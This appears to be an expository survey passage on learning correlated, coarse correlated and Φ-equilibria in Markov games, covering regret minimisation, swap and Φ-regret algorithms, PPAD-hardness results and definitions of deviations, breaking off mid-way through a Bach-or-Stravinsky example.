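# Learning Correlated and Φ-Equilibria in Markov Games

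## Markov games, correlated equilibria and regret

A Markov game, or stochastic game, models several players acting repeatedly in a shared environment. At each step the players choose actions simultaneously, and their joint choice determines each player's reward and influences the next state, or situation, they face. A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). If there is instead only one state and one step, the

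 model is a one-shot game, an ordinary game with a payoff table. Theorists understand both special cases well. The general case is harder because each player has to plan for future rewards that depend on the actions of other players, who are still learning.

An equilibrium is a pattern of play from which no player gains by deviating. The theory concerns whether players who each follow a simple learning rule, without negotiating or modeling one another, reach an equilibrium, and how many rounds they need. For one-shot games, a short argument about regret gives a good answer. Markov games require more work, but the central argument is the same.

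Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, defined Markov games, which Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley proved that two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, have an equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the current state, and Fink later extended the result to many players with arbitrary rewards. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, introduced the idea behind correlated equilibrium by letting players base their actions on correlated random signals. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, brought Shapley's model into machine learning with minimax-Q, an algorithm for zero-sum games, and tested it on a simplified version of soccer. Against opponents trained specifically to beat them, the minimax-Q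 policies won 35% and 37.5% of their games, while policies trained by ordinary single-agent Q-learning won none. In 2003, Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall combined Markov games with correlated equilibrium in correlated Q-learning, which computes a correlated equilibrium at each state from the current estimates of future reward. The method had no general guarantee of convergence, and Greenwald, Gondek and colleagues (2005), in *Multiagent Learning in Games*, reported that value iteration of this kind can cycle forever among policies.

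### The game and its values

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines an episodic Markov game with m players, S states and H steps per episode. Player i has A_i actions, and A is the largest A_i. Every episode begins in the same state s₁. At step h the players see the current state s and simultaneously pick actions, which together form the joint action a. Player i receives the reward r_{i,h}(s, a), usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the next state is drawn from the distribution P_h(· | s, a). The players' rewards can be related in any way, so the model covers cooperation, conflict and any mixture of the two.

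A policy specifies what a player does at each step, given the history so far and possibly some randomness. A joint policy is one policy per player, and all of them may use the same random draw, called the shared seed. For example, if the players see a common coin toss before the episode, they can agree to go left together on heads and right together on tails, which they could not achieve by randomising independently. When each player's randomness is independent of everyone else's, the joint policy is a product policy. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and step, so a joint Markov policy π is one probability distribution over joint actions, π_h(· | s), for each state and step.

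The value V_{i,h}(s) is the total reward player i expects from step h to the end, starting in state s, when everyone follows π. For a Markov policy it obeys the Bellman recursion:

V_{i,h}(s) = E[ r_{i,h}(s, a) + V_{i,h+1}(s′) ], with V_{i,H+1} = 0.

Here a is drawn from π_h(· | s) and s′ from P_h(· | s, a). The value of a state is the player's expected reward at the current step plus the expected value of the next state, so one pass from the last step back to the first computes every value. Fixing the joint action at step h, instead of averaging over it, gives the Q-function Q_{i,h}(s, a). If the joint policy depends on the history, the recursion fails in this form, because a player's expected return from a state then depends on how the game reached it.

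When the other players' Markov policies are fixed, player i faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The best value player i can achieve, V†_{i,h}(s), satisfies the same recursion with a maximum over player i's own action in front of the expectation. The difference V†_{i,1}(s₁) − V_{i,1}(s₁) is the most player i could gain by abandoning the joint policy π. Jin and colleagues use this difference to define approximate equilibria of the whole game. If it is at most ε for every player, π is an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, and if π is also a product policy, it is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium.

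Much of the older literature uses games that never end, in which a reward at step h is multiplied by γ^(h−1), for a discount factor γ below 1. Truncating such a game after H steps changes little if H is large enough. If the weights are normalised to sum to one, the steps after H have a total weight of γ^H, which is at most e^(−(1−γ)H). Setting H = log(1/ε)/(1−γ) makes this bound equal to ε, and *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) truncates the game at this point. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, H is about 460. The drawback is that a policy for the truncated game may depend on the step number, whereas Shapley's equilibria did not.

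### Three equilibria of a one-shot game

Without states and steps, each player i has only a payoff u_i(a, o), where a is the player's own action and o is the actions of all the others. In the game of Chicken, one player chooses the row and the other chooses the column. The payoffs here are the ones Greenwald and colleagues use, with the row player's listed first.

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
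| **Top** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Top and Left are the cautious actions. Being bold against a cautious opponent pays 7, and two bold players get nothing.

In a Nash equilibrium, players choose their actions independently, possibly at random, and no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, (Top, Right) and (Bottom, Left), one player earns 2 and the other earns 7. In the third, each player is cautious with probability 2/3 and earns 14/3, or about 4.67.

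Suppose a mediator draws one of the four cells at random, with probability 1/2 for (Top, Left), 1/4 each for (Top, Right) and (Bottom, Left), and 0 for (Bottom, Right), and tells each player only their own part. A row player who hears "Bottom" knows the column player heard "Left", so obeying yields 7 and switching yields 6. A row player who hears "Top" infers that the column player heard "Left" with probability 2/3. Obeying then yields (2/3)·6 + (1/3)·2 = 14/3 in expectation, and switching to Bottom yields (2/3)·7 = 14/3, so switching gains nothing. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for the column player. This distribution is therefore a correlated equilibrium (CE). It is not a Nash equilibrium, because players who independently chose Bottom and Right with probability 1/4 each would reach (Bottom, Right) with probability 1/16 instead of 0. Each player's expected payoff is 5.25, more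 than in the symmetric Nash equilibrium.

In general, a distribution p over joint actions is a CE if, for every player i and every pair of actions a and b,

Σ_o p(a, o) · [ u_i(b, o) − u_i(a, o) ] ≤ 0.

That is, a player who hears a never gains on average by playing b. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) asks for less. The player must decide whether to sign up before hearing anything, and the only alternative to obedience is a fixed action b:

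Σ_a Σ_o p(a, o) · [ u_i(b, o) − u_i(a, o) ] ≤ 0.

Summing the first condition over a gives the second, so every CE is a CCE. A Nash equilibrium is a CE that is a product distribution.

Chicken cannot show the difference between CE and CCE. When a player has two actions, "always play b" changes only the rounds in which the mediator recommended the other one, and so it is the same deviation as "play b on hearing a". It takes a third action to separate them. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, give an example due to Moulin and Vial, who introduced the coarse notion in 1978:

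| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Centre** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Suppose the mediator picks one of the three diagonal cells with equal probability. If both players obey, the row player's average payoff is (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4, while no fixed action gives more than 8/3. The same is true for the column player, so this is a CCE. It is not a CE, because a row player who is told to play Bottom knows that the column player will play Right, against which Top gives 4 and Bottom only 2. The only CE of this game is (Top, Left), which gives each player 3. The CCE therefore gives both players more than any CE does, but a third of the time it recommends Bottom, which is worse for the row player than Top whatever the column player does. The row player would follow that recommendation only after committing to it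 beforehand.

### Why not simply look for a Nash equilibrium?

Nash's definition needs no mediator or shared seed, and every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but finding one can be hard. The difficulty is described using PPAD, a class of problems in which a solution always exists and the task is to find it. The model problem is a directed graph in which each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. A short program computes any node's neighbours, but there is no list of the nodes. Given a node with an arrow out and none in, the solver must find another node with exactly one arrow. Such a node exists because the path from the start must end somewhere, but following the path may take exponentially many steps, and no known shortcut always works. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PPAD. Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard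 even for one-shot games. NP-hardness fits badly here because it is mostly about whether a solution exists. Like NP-hardness, PPAD-hardness is strong evidence of intractability rather than a proof.

If players using fast learning rules always reached a Nash equilibrium after a modest number of rounds, one computer could simulate them all and quickly solve a PPAD-hard problem. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that, regardless of computing time, in some games no dynamics meeting a minimal set of requirements converges to the Nash equilibria.

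CE and CCE avoid these difficulties because their conditions are linear in p, so a linear program can find one in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. They can also be computed in polynomial time in a Markov game whose rewards and transition probabilities are known. Each state at the last step is a one-shot game, so one can solve it, record the values and move back a step. If a joint action gives a player 1 now and leads half the time to the Chicken game above and half the time to a state worth nothing, its entry in the earlier table is 1 + 5.25/2 = 3.625. Over several steps, "CE" can mean more than one thing, depending on what a player knows when deviating. Daskalakis and colleagues treat backward induction in a known game as the easy case, and the problem becomes hard when the players do not know the game.

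### From regret to equilibrium

Suppose the players repeat a one-shot game for T rounds, and in round t player i plays a^t while the others play o^t. External regret compares what the player earned with what the best single action would have earned throughout, against the same moves by the others:

max over b of Σ_t [ u_i(b, o^t) − u_i(a^t, o^t) ].

Swap regret allows a finer sort of hindsight. The player may choose a rule φ that replaces each action with another, so that "whenever I played Bottom I should have played Top" is a legitimate complaint:

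max over φ of Σ_t [ u_i(φ(a^t), o^t) − u_i(a^t, o^t) ].

Rules that send every action to the same b are among the choices of φ, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret. It can be a good deal larger. If two players cycle along the diagonal of the three-action game, the row player averages 4 per round and the best fixed action would have averaged 8/3, which makes the average external regret −4/3. Replacing Bottom with Top would still have gained 2 in every third round, and the average swap regret is 2/3. (Both kinds of regret belong to a family called Φ-regret, in which Φ is the set of replacement rules allowed.)

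Some learning rules drive average regret of either kind to zero as T grows, whatever the other players do. One well-known rule for external regret picks each action with probability proportional to a weight that grows exponentially with the total reward the action would have earned so far.

The link to equilibrium takes three lines. Let p̂ be the empirical distribution of play, so that p̂(a, o) is the fraction of rounds in which player i played a and the others played o. For any fixed action b,

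Σ_a Σ_o p̂(a, o) · [ u_i(b, o) − u_i(a, o) ] = (1/T) · Σ_t [ u_i(b, o^t) − u_i(a^t, o^t) ].

The right-hand side is at most player i's average external regret. If every player's average external regret is at most ε, then no player can gain more than ε by deviating from p̂ to a fixed action, so p̂ is by definition an ε-approximate CCE.

The same derivation with φ(a) in place of b shows that if every player's average swap regret is at most ε, then p̂ is an ε-approximate CE. Greenwald and colleagues credit Foster and Vohra (1997) with the asymptotic version, in which play converges to the set of correlated equilibria.

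The equilibrium is p̂, the distribution of joint play over all rounds, and the players' behaviour in the final round may be far from any equilibrium. If each player independently plays their own average behaviour, the correlation is lost and the result need not be an equilibrium, although in two-player zero-sum games these averages do form an approximate Nash equilibrium. To play p̂ afterwards, the group needs a shared seed that picks a round t at random, and everyone then repeats what they did in that round. The proof requires no mediator and no assumptions about how the players chose their actions or whether they knew the game.

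### The curse of multiagents

Ten players with ten actions each have 10^10 joint actions but only 100 individual ones. Jin and colleagues call the growth in the number of joint actions the curse of multiagents, and use this example to show that it is a problem even in small games. A linear program for a CE of this game has ten billion unknowns. A learner estimating the transition probabilities has to sample every joint action in every state, and sampling each one just once, at one per second, would take more than 300 years for a single state. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) analyse the direct approach, which estimates the whole game from samples and then solves the estimate, and find that the number of samples it needs is proportional to the number of joint actions. A table of Q-values also needs an entry for every joint action, while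 a table of V-values needs only one number per player for each state and step, however many others are playing.

In one-shot games, regret minimisation avoids the curse. Each player tracks only their own ten actions and treats the other nine players as part of an unpredictable environment. Even a player who sees only the payoff of the action they took can keep external regret over T rounds to roughly √(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Average regret therefore falls below ε after about A/ε² rounds, and the number of players affects this bound at most through logarithmic factors.

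The regret argument extends to a Markov game if we treat each complete policy as one action in a one-shot game, but a player with 10 actions, 5 states and 4 steps then has 10^20 deterministic Markov policies to track. Jin and colleagues note that no computationally efficient algorithm guarantees low regret in a Markov game against arbitrary opponents. Running a separate small learner at each state keeps the computation manageable, but the payoff of an action at step h includes the value of the next state, which shifts as the learners at later steps change their behaviour.

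## Φ-regret in one-shot games

External regret and swap regret differ only in the deviations that a player considers in hindsight. *A General Class of No-Regret Algorithms and Game-Theoretic Equilibria* (Greenwald and Jafari, 2003) makes the set of deviations a parameter, Φ, and defines a form of regret and a matching equilibrium for each Φ. A larger Φ gives a stronger equilibrium, but learning it takes more rounds and more computation. In games with very many actions, learning the equilibrium for the largest Φ is infeasible.

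Suppose that in round t a player with A actions uses a mixed strategy x^t, which assigns a probability to each action. Let u^t list the expected payoff of each action against the others' play in that round. The player then expects to earn the sum of x^t(a)·u^t(a) over all actions a, written ⟨x^t, u^t⟩. A deviation φ turns each mixed strategy into another one, and the Φ-regret over T rounds is

max over φ in Φ of Σ_t ⟨φ(x^t) − x^t, u^t⟩.

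The replacement rules behind swap regret fit this definition. A rule that replaces Bottom with Top moves all the probability of Bottom onto Top.

An ε-approximate Φ-equilibrium is a joint distribution μ over the players' strategies such that, for every player i and every φ in that player's set Φ_i,

E[ u_i(φ(x_i), x_o) − u_i(x_i, x_o) ] ≤ ε,

where x_o stands for the strategies of all the others. The earlier argument from regret to equilibrium carries over without change. If every player's average Φ-regret is at most ε, then picking one of the T rounds at random and having everyone repeat their mixed strategy from it is an ε-approximate Φ-equilibrium.

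### Which deviations to include

With A actions, there are A constant maps, each of which sends every strategy to one fixed action. Regret against these maps is external regret, and the corresponding equilibrium is CCE. Swap regret, which corresponds to CE, is measured against the A^A rules that assign each action a replacement, possibly itself. Internal regret is measured against the A(A − 1) rules that replace a single action with a different one and leave the rest alone. For ten actions, these three sets have 10, ten billion and 90 members, respectively.

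The 90 single replacements are enough to define a CE, because the gain from any rule is the sum of the gains from its replacements. If no single replacement gains more than δ, no rule gains more than Aδ. *No-Regret Learning in Convex Games* (Gordon, Greenwald and Marks, 2008) therefore treats internal and swap regret as equivalent in games with a payoff table, and describes external regret as the only other kind known to be of interest in these games.

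The set of replacement rules can be chosen more finely, however. In Moulin and Vial's three-action game, where the mediator picks a diagonal cell at random, the row player has 27 replacement rules. A row player told to play Top loses 2 by switching, and one told to play Centre loses 6 or 7. One told to play Bottom gains 2 by switching to Top and loses 2 by switching to Centre. The only profitable rule is therefore the one that replaces Bottom with Top and changes nothing else. The column player's only profitable rule replaces Middle with Left and changes nothing else. The diagonal distribution is an equilibrium for every set of replacement rules that omits these two.

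### Running a learner over the deviations

A learner with low external regret can still have high swap regret. *Introduction*, the first chapter of a 2026 tutorial on Φ-regret, notes that the exponential-weights rule can have swap regret that grows in proportion to T. Gordon and colleagues found a way to use such a rule anyway, by running it over the deviations instead of the actions. Each round has four steps:

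1. An inner learner, which has low external regret over the set Φ, outputs a deviation φ^t.
2. The player finds a fixed point of φ^t, a strategy x^t with φ^t(x^t) = x^t, and plays it.
3. The player observes the payoffs u^t.
4. The player reports to the inner learner that each φ in Φ would have earned ⟨φ(x^t), u^t⟩.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists whenever φ^t is continuous and maps a closed, bounded convex set to itself.

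The proof that this works is short. Because x^t = φ^t(x^t), for any φ in Φ

Σ_t ⟨φ(x^t) − x^t, u^t⟩ = Σ_t ⟨φ(x^t), u^t⟩ − Σ_t ⟨φ^t(x^t), u^t⟩.

The first sum on the right is what the inner learner would have earned by choosing φ in every round, and the second is what it did earn. Maximizing both sides over φ in Φ gives the player's Φ-regret on the left and the inner learner's external regret on the right, so the two are equal. An approximate fixed point also suffices. Gordon and colleagues allow an error of 1/√t in round t, and these errors sum to order √T, so their average over T rounds goes to zero.

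Suppose a player has two actions, and the inner learner's deviation sends action 1 to (0.9, 0.1) and action 2 to (0.3, 0.7). The deviation moves a tenth of the probability on action 1 to action 2, and three tenths of the probability on action 2 to action 1. At a fixed point these two amounts are equal, so 0.1·x(1) = 0.3·x(2), and the player uses (0.75, 0.25). The deviation cannot improve on this strategy because it leaves the strategy unchanged.

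For swap regret, a deviation is a matrix with one column per action, where column a is the probability distribution over actions that replaces action a. The columns can be chosen independently, so the inner learner can use a separate external-regret learner for each. The fixed point is a stationary distribution of the Markov chain defined by the matrix and can be found by solving a linear system. If the player assigns probability x(a) to action a, the learner for column a receives the payoffs multiplied by x(a), because its column redistributes only that much probability.

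Suppose action 1 in the example has payoff 0 and action 2 has payoff 1, so the player earns 0.25. The first learner receives the payoffs (0, 0.75) and earns 0.1·0.75 = 0.075, and the second receives (0, 0.25) and earns 0.7·0.25 = 0.175. Together they earn 0.25, the same as the player. If each learner now multiplies its weights by the exponential of the payoffs it received (a large step, chosen to make the change visible), the columns become about (0.81, 0.19) and (0.25, 0.75). The new fixed point is about (0.57, 0.43), so the probability of the better action has risen from 0.25 to 0.43.

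Blum and Mansour had already developed an algorithm of this kind for swap regret. Adding up A separate regret bounds would give roughly A√(T log A), but the scaling of the payoffs improves this. The squares of the probabilities x(a) sum to at most 1, so the learners share the stakes of a single learner. With a step size η, the tutorial's bound for payoffs between 0 and 1 is

A log A / η + ηT,

and the best η makes it 2√(TA log A). Average swap regret is then at most ε after 4A log A/ε² rounds. The same calculation for external regret, which needs only one learner, gives 4 log A/ε². For ten actions and ε = 0.1 these are about 9,200 and 920 rounds. Here the player observes the payoff of every action after each round. V-learning has to do the same job at each state while seeing only the payoff of the action taken.

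### When strategies form a convex set

Many games have too many actions to list. The number of routes through a road network can be exponential in the number of roads, but a randomised choice of route can be described briefly by the probability of using each road. Such descriptions form a convex set X in d dimensions, and the individual routes are its corners. *Learning correlated equilibria in games with compact sets of strategies* (Stoltz and Lugosi, 2005) proves that suitable regret-minimising play converges to the set of correlated equilibria when the strategy sets are convex and compact. The proof does not give a practical algorithm because, as Gordon and colleagues point out, the time and memory required would grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

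Convex sets also open up a range of deviations between the constant maps and the full set. Consider a player who makes two yes-or-no decisions at once. X is the unit square, its corners are the four pairs of answers, and there are 4^4 = 256 ways to replace corners with corners. A linear map, with a constant term allowed, must satisfy

φ(1,1) = φ(1,0) + φ(0,1) − φ(0,0),

so it cannot move one corner and leave the other three in place. "Whenever I answered yes twice, I should have answered no twice" is therefore a swap deviation but not a linear one. The difference disappears when X is the set of all probability distributions over a list of actions. Its corners can then move independently, and every replacement rule is linear.

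Gordon and colleagues studied three sets between the extremes:

- **Extensive-form deviations** apply to games played as a tree of decisions. The player follows the plan up to a chosen decision and switches to another plan from there.
- **Linear deviations** are all the linear maps from X to itself, and include the extensive-form ones.
- **Finite-element deviations** divide X into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and are linear on each piece. On the square they can move each corner freely.

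No regret against one of these sets implies no regret against the sets before it, and the three resulting notions of regret differ from one another and from external and swap regret. The finite-element version leads to correlated equilibria if the players use only the corners of X. But it runs one learner per corner, and d yes-or-no decisions give 2^d corners.

How an algorithm represents Φ can matter as much as how large Φ is. Hazan and Kale's earlier algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of corners of Φ. When X is a d-dimensional cube, the set of linear maps from X to itself has (2d)^d corners, about 10^13 for d = 10. Gordon and colleagues' algorithm works directly with the maps as matrices, which have d² = 100 entries each.

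For a general convex X, it can also be computationally hard to tell whether a linear map keeps all of X inside X. *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025) describes how Constantinos Daskalakis, Gabriele Farina and three co-authors avoided this problem. Their algorithm chooses maps from a simpler set that contains Φ. If the chosen map has a fixed point in X, the player can use that point, even if the map sends other points of X outside X. If the algorithm instead finds a point that the map sends outside X, it shrinks the simpler set to exclude that map and tries again. This never removes a member of Φ, so low regret against the simpler set implies low regret against Φ. The algorithm made it possible to minimize regret against all linear deviations efficiently.

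### Nonlinear deviations

For nonlinear maps, step 2 of the construction, finding a fixed point, becomes the bottleneck. This is PPAD-hard for general continuous maps, so a player who had to do it in every round would face a problem as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium.

A player who may randomise over points of X does not need a fixed point of φ and can use an expected fixed point, which is a distribution over points x for which the average of φ(x) equals the average of x. This is enough because payoffs are linear, so only these averages enter the regret proof. The player can find an approximate expected fixed point by starting at any point x₁, applying φ repeatedly to get x₂ = φ(x₁), x₃ = φ(x₂) and so on, and choosing uniformly among the first n points. The average of φ(x) − x over these points telescopes to (xₙ₊₁ − x₁)/n, so the error shrinks like 1/n. This works even if φ is not continuous.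 For example, the map on [0, 1] that sends every point below 1/2 to 1 and every other point to 0 has no fixed point, but choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability gives an exact expected fixed point. A player restricted to single points of X faces a PPAD-hard problem, even when Φ contains only low-degree polynomials.

Zhang and colleagues combined expected fixed points with the method of cutting down a simpler set. Their result covers any Φ whose members have the form φ(x) = M·m(x) + c. Here m(x) is a fixed list of k′ features of x, while the matrix M and the vector c vary from one deviation to the next. The dimension of Φ is the number of free entries, k = k′d + d. For the two yes-or-no decisions, add the product x₁x₂ to the features x₁ and x₂. Then Φ has dimension 8, and it contains the map

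φ(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₁x₂, x₂ − x₁x₂),

which sends (1,1) to (0,0) and leaves the other corners where they are. This is the deviation that no linear map could express. Polynomials of degree ℓ in d variables have dimension d^{O(ℓ)}, which is polynomial in d if ℓ is fixed.

For a k-dimensional Φ, the algorithm brings average Φ-regret below ε in poly(d, k)/ε² rounds, whatever the other players do. In the other direction, Zhang and colleagues construct a k-dimensional Φ and a sequence of payoffs for which the regret stays at least ε as long as T is below

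min{ √k/4, exp(Ω(ε^{−1/6})) }.

The construction makes √k actions useful and all the others bad. Maps among the useful actions are √k × √k matrices, so they have k entries. At high accuracy, the upper and lower bounds are both polynomial in k, but with different exponents. The dimension of Φ therefore determines, up to a power, how many rounds a learner needs in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues did not try to optimise the polynomial, and they would like to replace the ellipsoid method their algorithm relies on with something more practical.

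*Phi-Regret and Multicalibration*, a later chapter of the tutorial, presents a 2026 method by Farina and Perdomo that achieves low Φ-regret through forecasting rather than fixed points.

### Swap regret with very many actions

With N actions, the algorithm of Blum and Mansour needs about N log N/ε² rounds to bring average swap regret down to ε, which is impractical when N is the number of routes through a network. A bound on internal regret is too weak when N is large, because swap regret can be up to N times larger. For example, a player who picks uniformly among N actions plays each with probability 1/N, so replacing one action hardly changes the payoff, and internal regret is small even if the player is doing badly.

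In 2024, Dagan, Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich, and independently Peng and Rubinstein, reduced the required number of rounds to (log N)^{Õ(1/ε)}, where Õ hides logarithmic factors. Their algorithms stack copies of an external-regret learner that update at different speeds, and play the average of the copies' current recommendations. The algorithms need about 1/ε layers, and each one multiplies the number of rounds, so 1/ε appears in the exponent.

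The improvement is large only at modest accuracy. The player in the earlier example has N = 10^20 deterministic Markov policies, so log N is about 46. If the exponent were exactly 1/ε, the new bound at ε = 0.1 would be about 4 × 10^16 rounds, compared with about 5 × 10^23 for the older bound of N log N/ε². At ε = 0.05, the new bound would be about 2 × 10^33 rounds, and the older algorithm would need fewer.

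No learner can do much better in general. Dagan and co-authors showed that if T is below N/4, an opponent can force average swap regret of order 1/(log T)^5. Driving regret below ε therefore takes either N/4 rounds or a number exponential in a power of 1/ε. That opponent can choose payoffs for the N actions freely, but payoffs in a convex game must be linear in a strategy with d coordinates, which might have made learning easier.

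It does not help enough. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, built sequential decision problems in which the average swap regret of every learner is at least ε as long as T is at most

exp(Ω(min{ d^{1/14}, ε^{−1/6} })).

The proof represents each of N abstract actions by a random vector of plus and minus ones, suitably scaled. Exponentially many such vectors can be almost perpendicular to one another. A linear payoff along one vector therefore rewards that action and gives almost nothing to the rest, which imitates the freely chosen payoffs of the earlier proof. The learner cannot prepare for a vector it has not yet seen. The bound holds whatever the learner's computing power, even if the payoffs are fixed in advance without regard to what the learner does.

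### Computing correlated equilibria without a payoff table

Despite a lower bound on learning, a computer that knows the whole game might still find a CE by another method. A linear program can find one in a game with a payoff table, but it needs a variable for every joint action. Anagnostides and colleagues considered polytope games, where each player's strategy set is a region with flat faces and payoffs are linear in each player's own strategy. They proved that computing an approximate CE of such a game is PPAD-complete, and so polynomial-time equivalent to computing a Nash equilibrium. The theorem holds under conditions on the accuracy and on the size of the answer, which are explained in the proof.

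The proof builds a game from a map f on a d-dimensional cube whose fixed points are hard to find. Player 1 chooses a point x and player 2 chooses a point y. Player 1 loses the squared distance between x and y, and player 2 loses the squared distance between y and f(x). In any pure Nash equilibrium, x = y = f(x), so x is a fixed point of f. In a CE, each point x recommended to player 1 must equal the expected value of y given x, and each point y recommended to player 2 must equal the expected value of f(x) given y. Every point recommended to player 1 is therefore a weighted average of values of f at recommended points. Anagnostides and colleagues call a finite set with this property a fixed set.

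A fixed set need not contain a fixed point. If f rotates a disc by a third of a turn, the corners of an equilateral triangle around the centre are a fixed set, but the only fixed point is the centre. The remedy is to slow the map down. Define

f_α(x) = (1 − α)x + αf(x),

which has the same fixed points as f but moves each point only a fraction α of the way. Suppose k points form a cycle of f_α. Each step has length at most α, in suitable units, so the whole cycle has diameter at most kα. The displacements f(x) − x around the cycle add up to zero, and they are nearly equal because the points are close together. Each displacement must therefore be nearly zero, which makes every point of the cycle an approximate fixed point of f.

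For general fixed sets, where each point is an average of several images, the proof runs copies of the map at several speeds side by side. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra supplied this step, and the researchers then simplified it.

The cycle argument fails if k is large compared with 1/α, and a similar limit applies to the theorem. For every fixed C there is a c such that it is PPAD-hard to find a d^{−c}-approximate CE that lists at most d^C strategy profiles, even for two players with the quadratic payoffs above. Without the limit on the list's length, finding fixed sets becomes easy at moderate accuracy, because applying f repeatedly yields an ε-approximate fixed set of about 1/ε points. The theorem is therefore evidence against algorithms whose running time is polynomial in d and log(1/ε), but does not by itself exclude running times polynomial in 1/ε.

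Polytope games do not allow squared distances as payoffs, so the proof instead approximates the squares using the constraints that define the strategy sets. The problem is then PPAD-hard when the accuracy is exponentially fine in the size of the game's description. At inverse-polynomial accuracy, hardness follows from the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which holds that a certain PPAD-hard problem about circuits stays hard even if a small fraction of the gates may fail. OpenAI recently announced a proof of the conjecture, but Anagnostides and colleagues treat their theorem as conditional on the conjecture until human experts have verified the proof. The complexity of computing a CE remains open for extensive-form games, whose strategy sets are a special kind of polytope.

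Restricting Φ makes the problem tractable again. For a multilinear game, such as a polytope game, Zhang and colleagues' method computes an ε-approximate Φ-equilibrium in time polynomial in k and log(1/ε). Anagnostides and colleagues extended part of this to concave games, where a player's payoff may curve downwards as a function of their own strategy. With a constant number of players and a Φ of polynomial dimension, their algorithm takes time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε. Repeated application of φ is again the main ingredient. If x₀, x₁, …, x_n are successive points, the average gain from φ over the first n is

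[ u(x_n) − u(x₀) ] / n,

which is at most 1/n for any payoff function u with values between 0 and 1.

The dependence can be improved from 1/ε to log(1/ε) when payoffs are quadratic. For general concave payoffs, even if Φ contains a single deviation, an algorithm with log(1/ε) dependence would also find fixed points of contractions (maps that bring every pair of points closer together) under any given norm. No polynomial-time algorithm for that problem is known, and one would also solve the zero-sum stochastic games that Shapley introduced in 1953.

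## What counts as a deviation in a Markov game

A player who deviates in a one-shot game replaces one action with another, but in a Markov game the player has H actions to replace, and each replacement can change the states that follow. The player may also know more or less about the recommendations still to come. "Correlated equilibrium of a Markov game" can therefore mean several different things.

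Game theorists had already met this difficulty in extensive-form games, which are trees of decisions where players may have private information. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) cites a 1993 paper by Forges with "five legitimate definitions of correlated equilibrium" for these games, and *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) studies six. For Markov games, the three main notions, from weakest to strongest, are CCE, CE and normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE).

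### Ignoring the recommendations

The history at step h is τ_h = (s₁, a₁, …, s_{h−1}, a_{h−1}, s_h), where a_k is the joint action at step k. In a joint policy π, player i's recommendation at step h is π_{i,h}(ω, τ_h), where ω is the shared seed.

In a CCE deviation, player i ignores the recommendations and plays their own policy, chosen without knowing ω. This policy can still depend on the history. To define these deviations, Jin and colleagues assume that players see one another's past actions, although V-learning does not require this.

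CCE is a weak requirement because a player who deviates must ignore the recommendations for the whole episode. Suppose that at step 1 the players face Moulin and Vial's three-action game, in which obeying the mediator earns 4 on average and the best fixed action earns 8/3. At step 2 each player chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, whatever the other does, and the mediator recommends the action worth 0. Obeying at both steps earns 4, while the best policy that ignores the recommendations earns 8/3 + 1 = 11/3, so the joint policy is a CCE. A player who obeyed at step 1 and switched to the better action at step 2 would earn 5, but the definition of CCE does not allow this deviation.

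### Changing each recommendation as it arrives

The CE used in work on V-learning allows it. Jin and colleagues, and independently Song, Mei and Bai (2021), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, define a strategy modification φ_i as a collection of maps, one for each step and history. A player who hears b at step h, after history τ_h, plays

φ_{i,h}(τ_h, b).

The modified policy φ_i ⋄ π_i therefore takes the action φ_{i,h}(τ_h, π_{i,h}(ω, τ_h)), while the other players continue to follow π. The joint policy is an ε-approximate CE if, for every player i and every φ_i,

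V_{i,1}(s₁ ; φ_i ⋄ π_i, π_{−i}) − V_{i,1}(s₁ ; π) ≤ ε,

where π_{−i} denotes the policies of the others. Both values are expectations over the same seed, so the deviating player keeps whatever coordination the recommendations provide. The player also goes on receiving recommendations after deviating.

Every CE is a CCE. A modification whose maps do not depend on b amounts to an independent policy, so the modifications include every deviation in the definition of a CCE.

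### Seeing the whole policy first

For an NFCE, the mediator draws a complete policy for each player and reveals it to that player before the episode begins. The player may then switch to any other policy, so the deviations are all maps from policies to policies. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) defines an NFCE as an ordinary CE of the one-shot game in which each action is an entire history-dependent policy.

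The example has two stages. Player 1 first chooses whether to stop, for a payoff of 5/4, or enter the game "Bach or Stravinsky". In that game, the players earn (2, 1) if both choose Bach, (1, 2) if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if their choices differ. The mediator tells player 1 to enter and tosses a fair coin to decide which concert to recommend to both players.

Obeying earns player 1 an average of (2 + 1)/2 = 3/2. If player 1 learns the coin's result only after entering, no deviation helps. Stopping earns 5/4, and switching concerts once inside earns 0. Player 2 cannot gain by switching either, so the joint policy is a CE.

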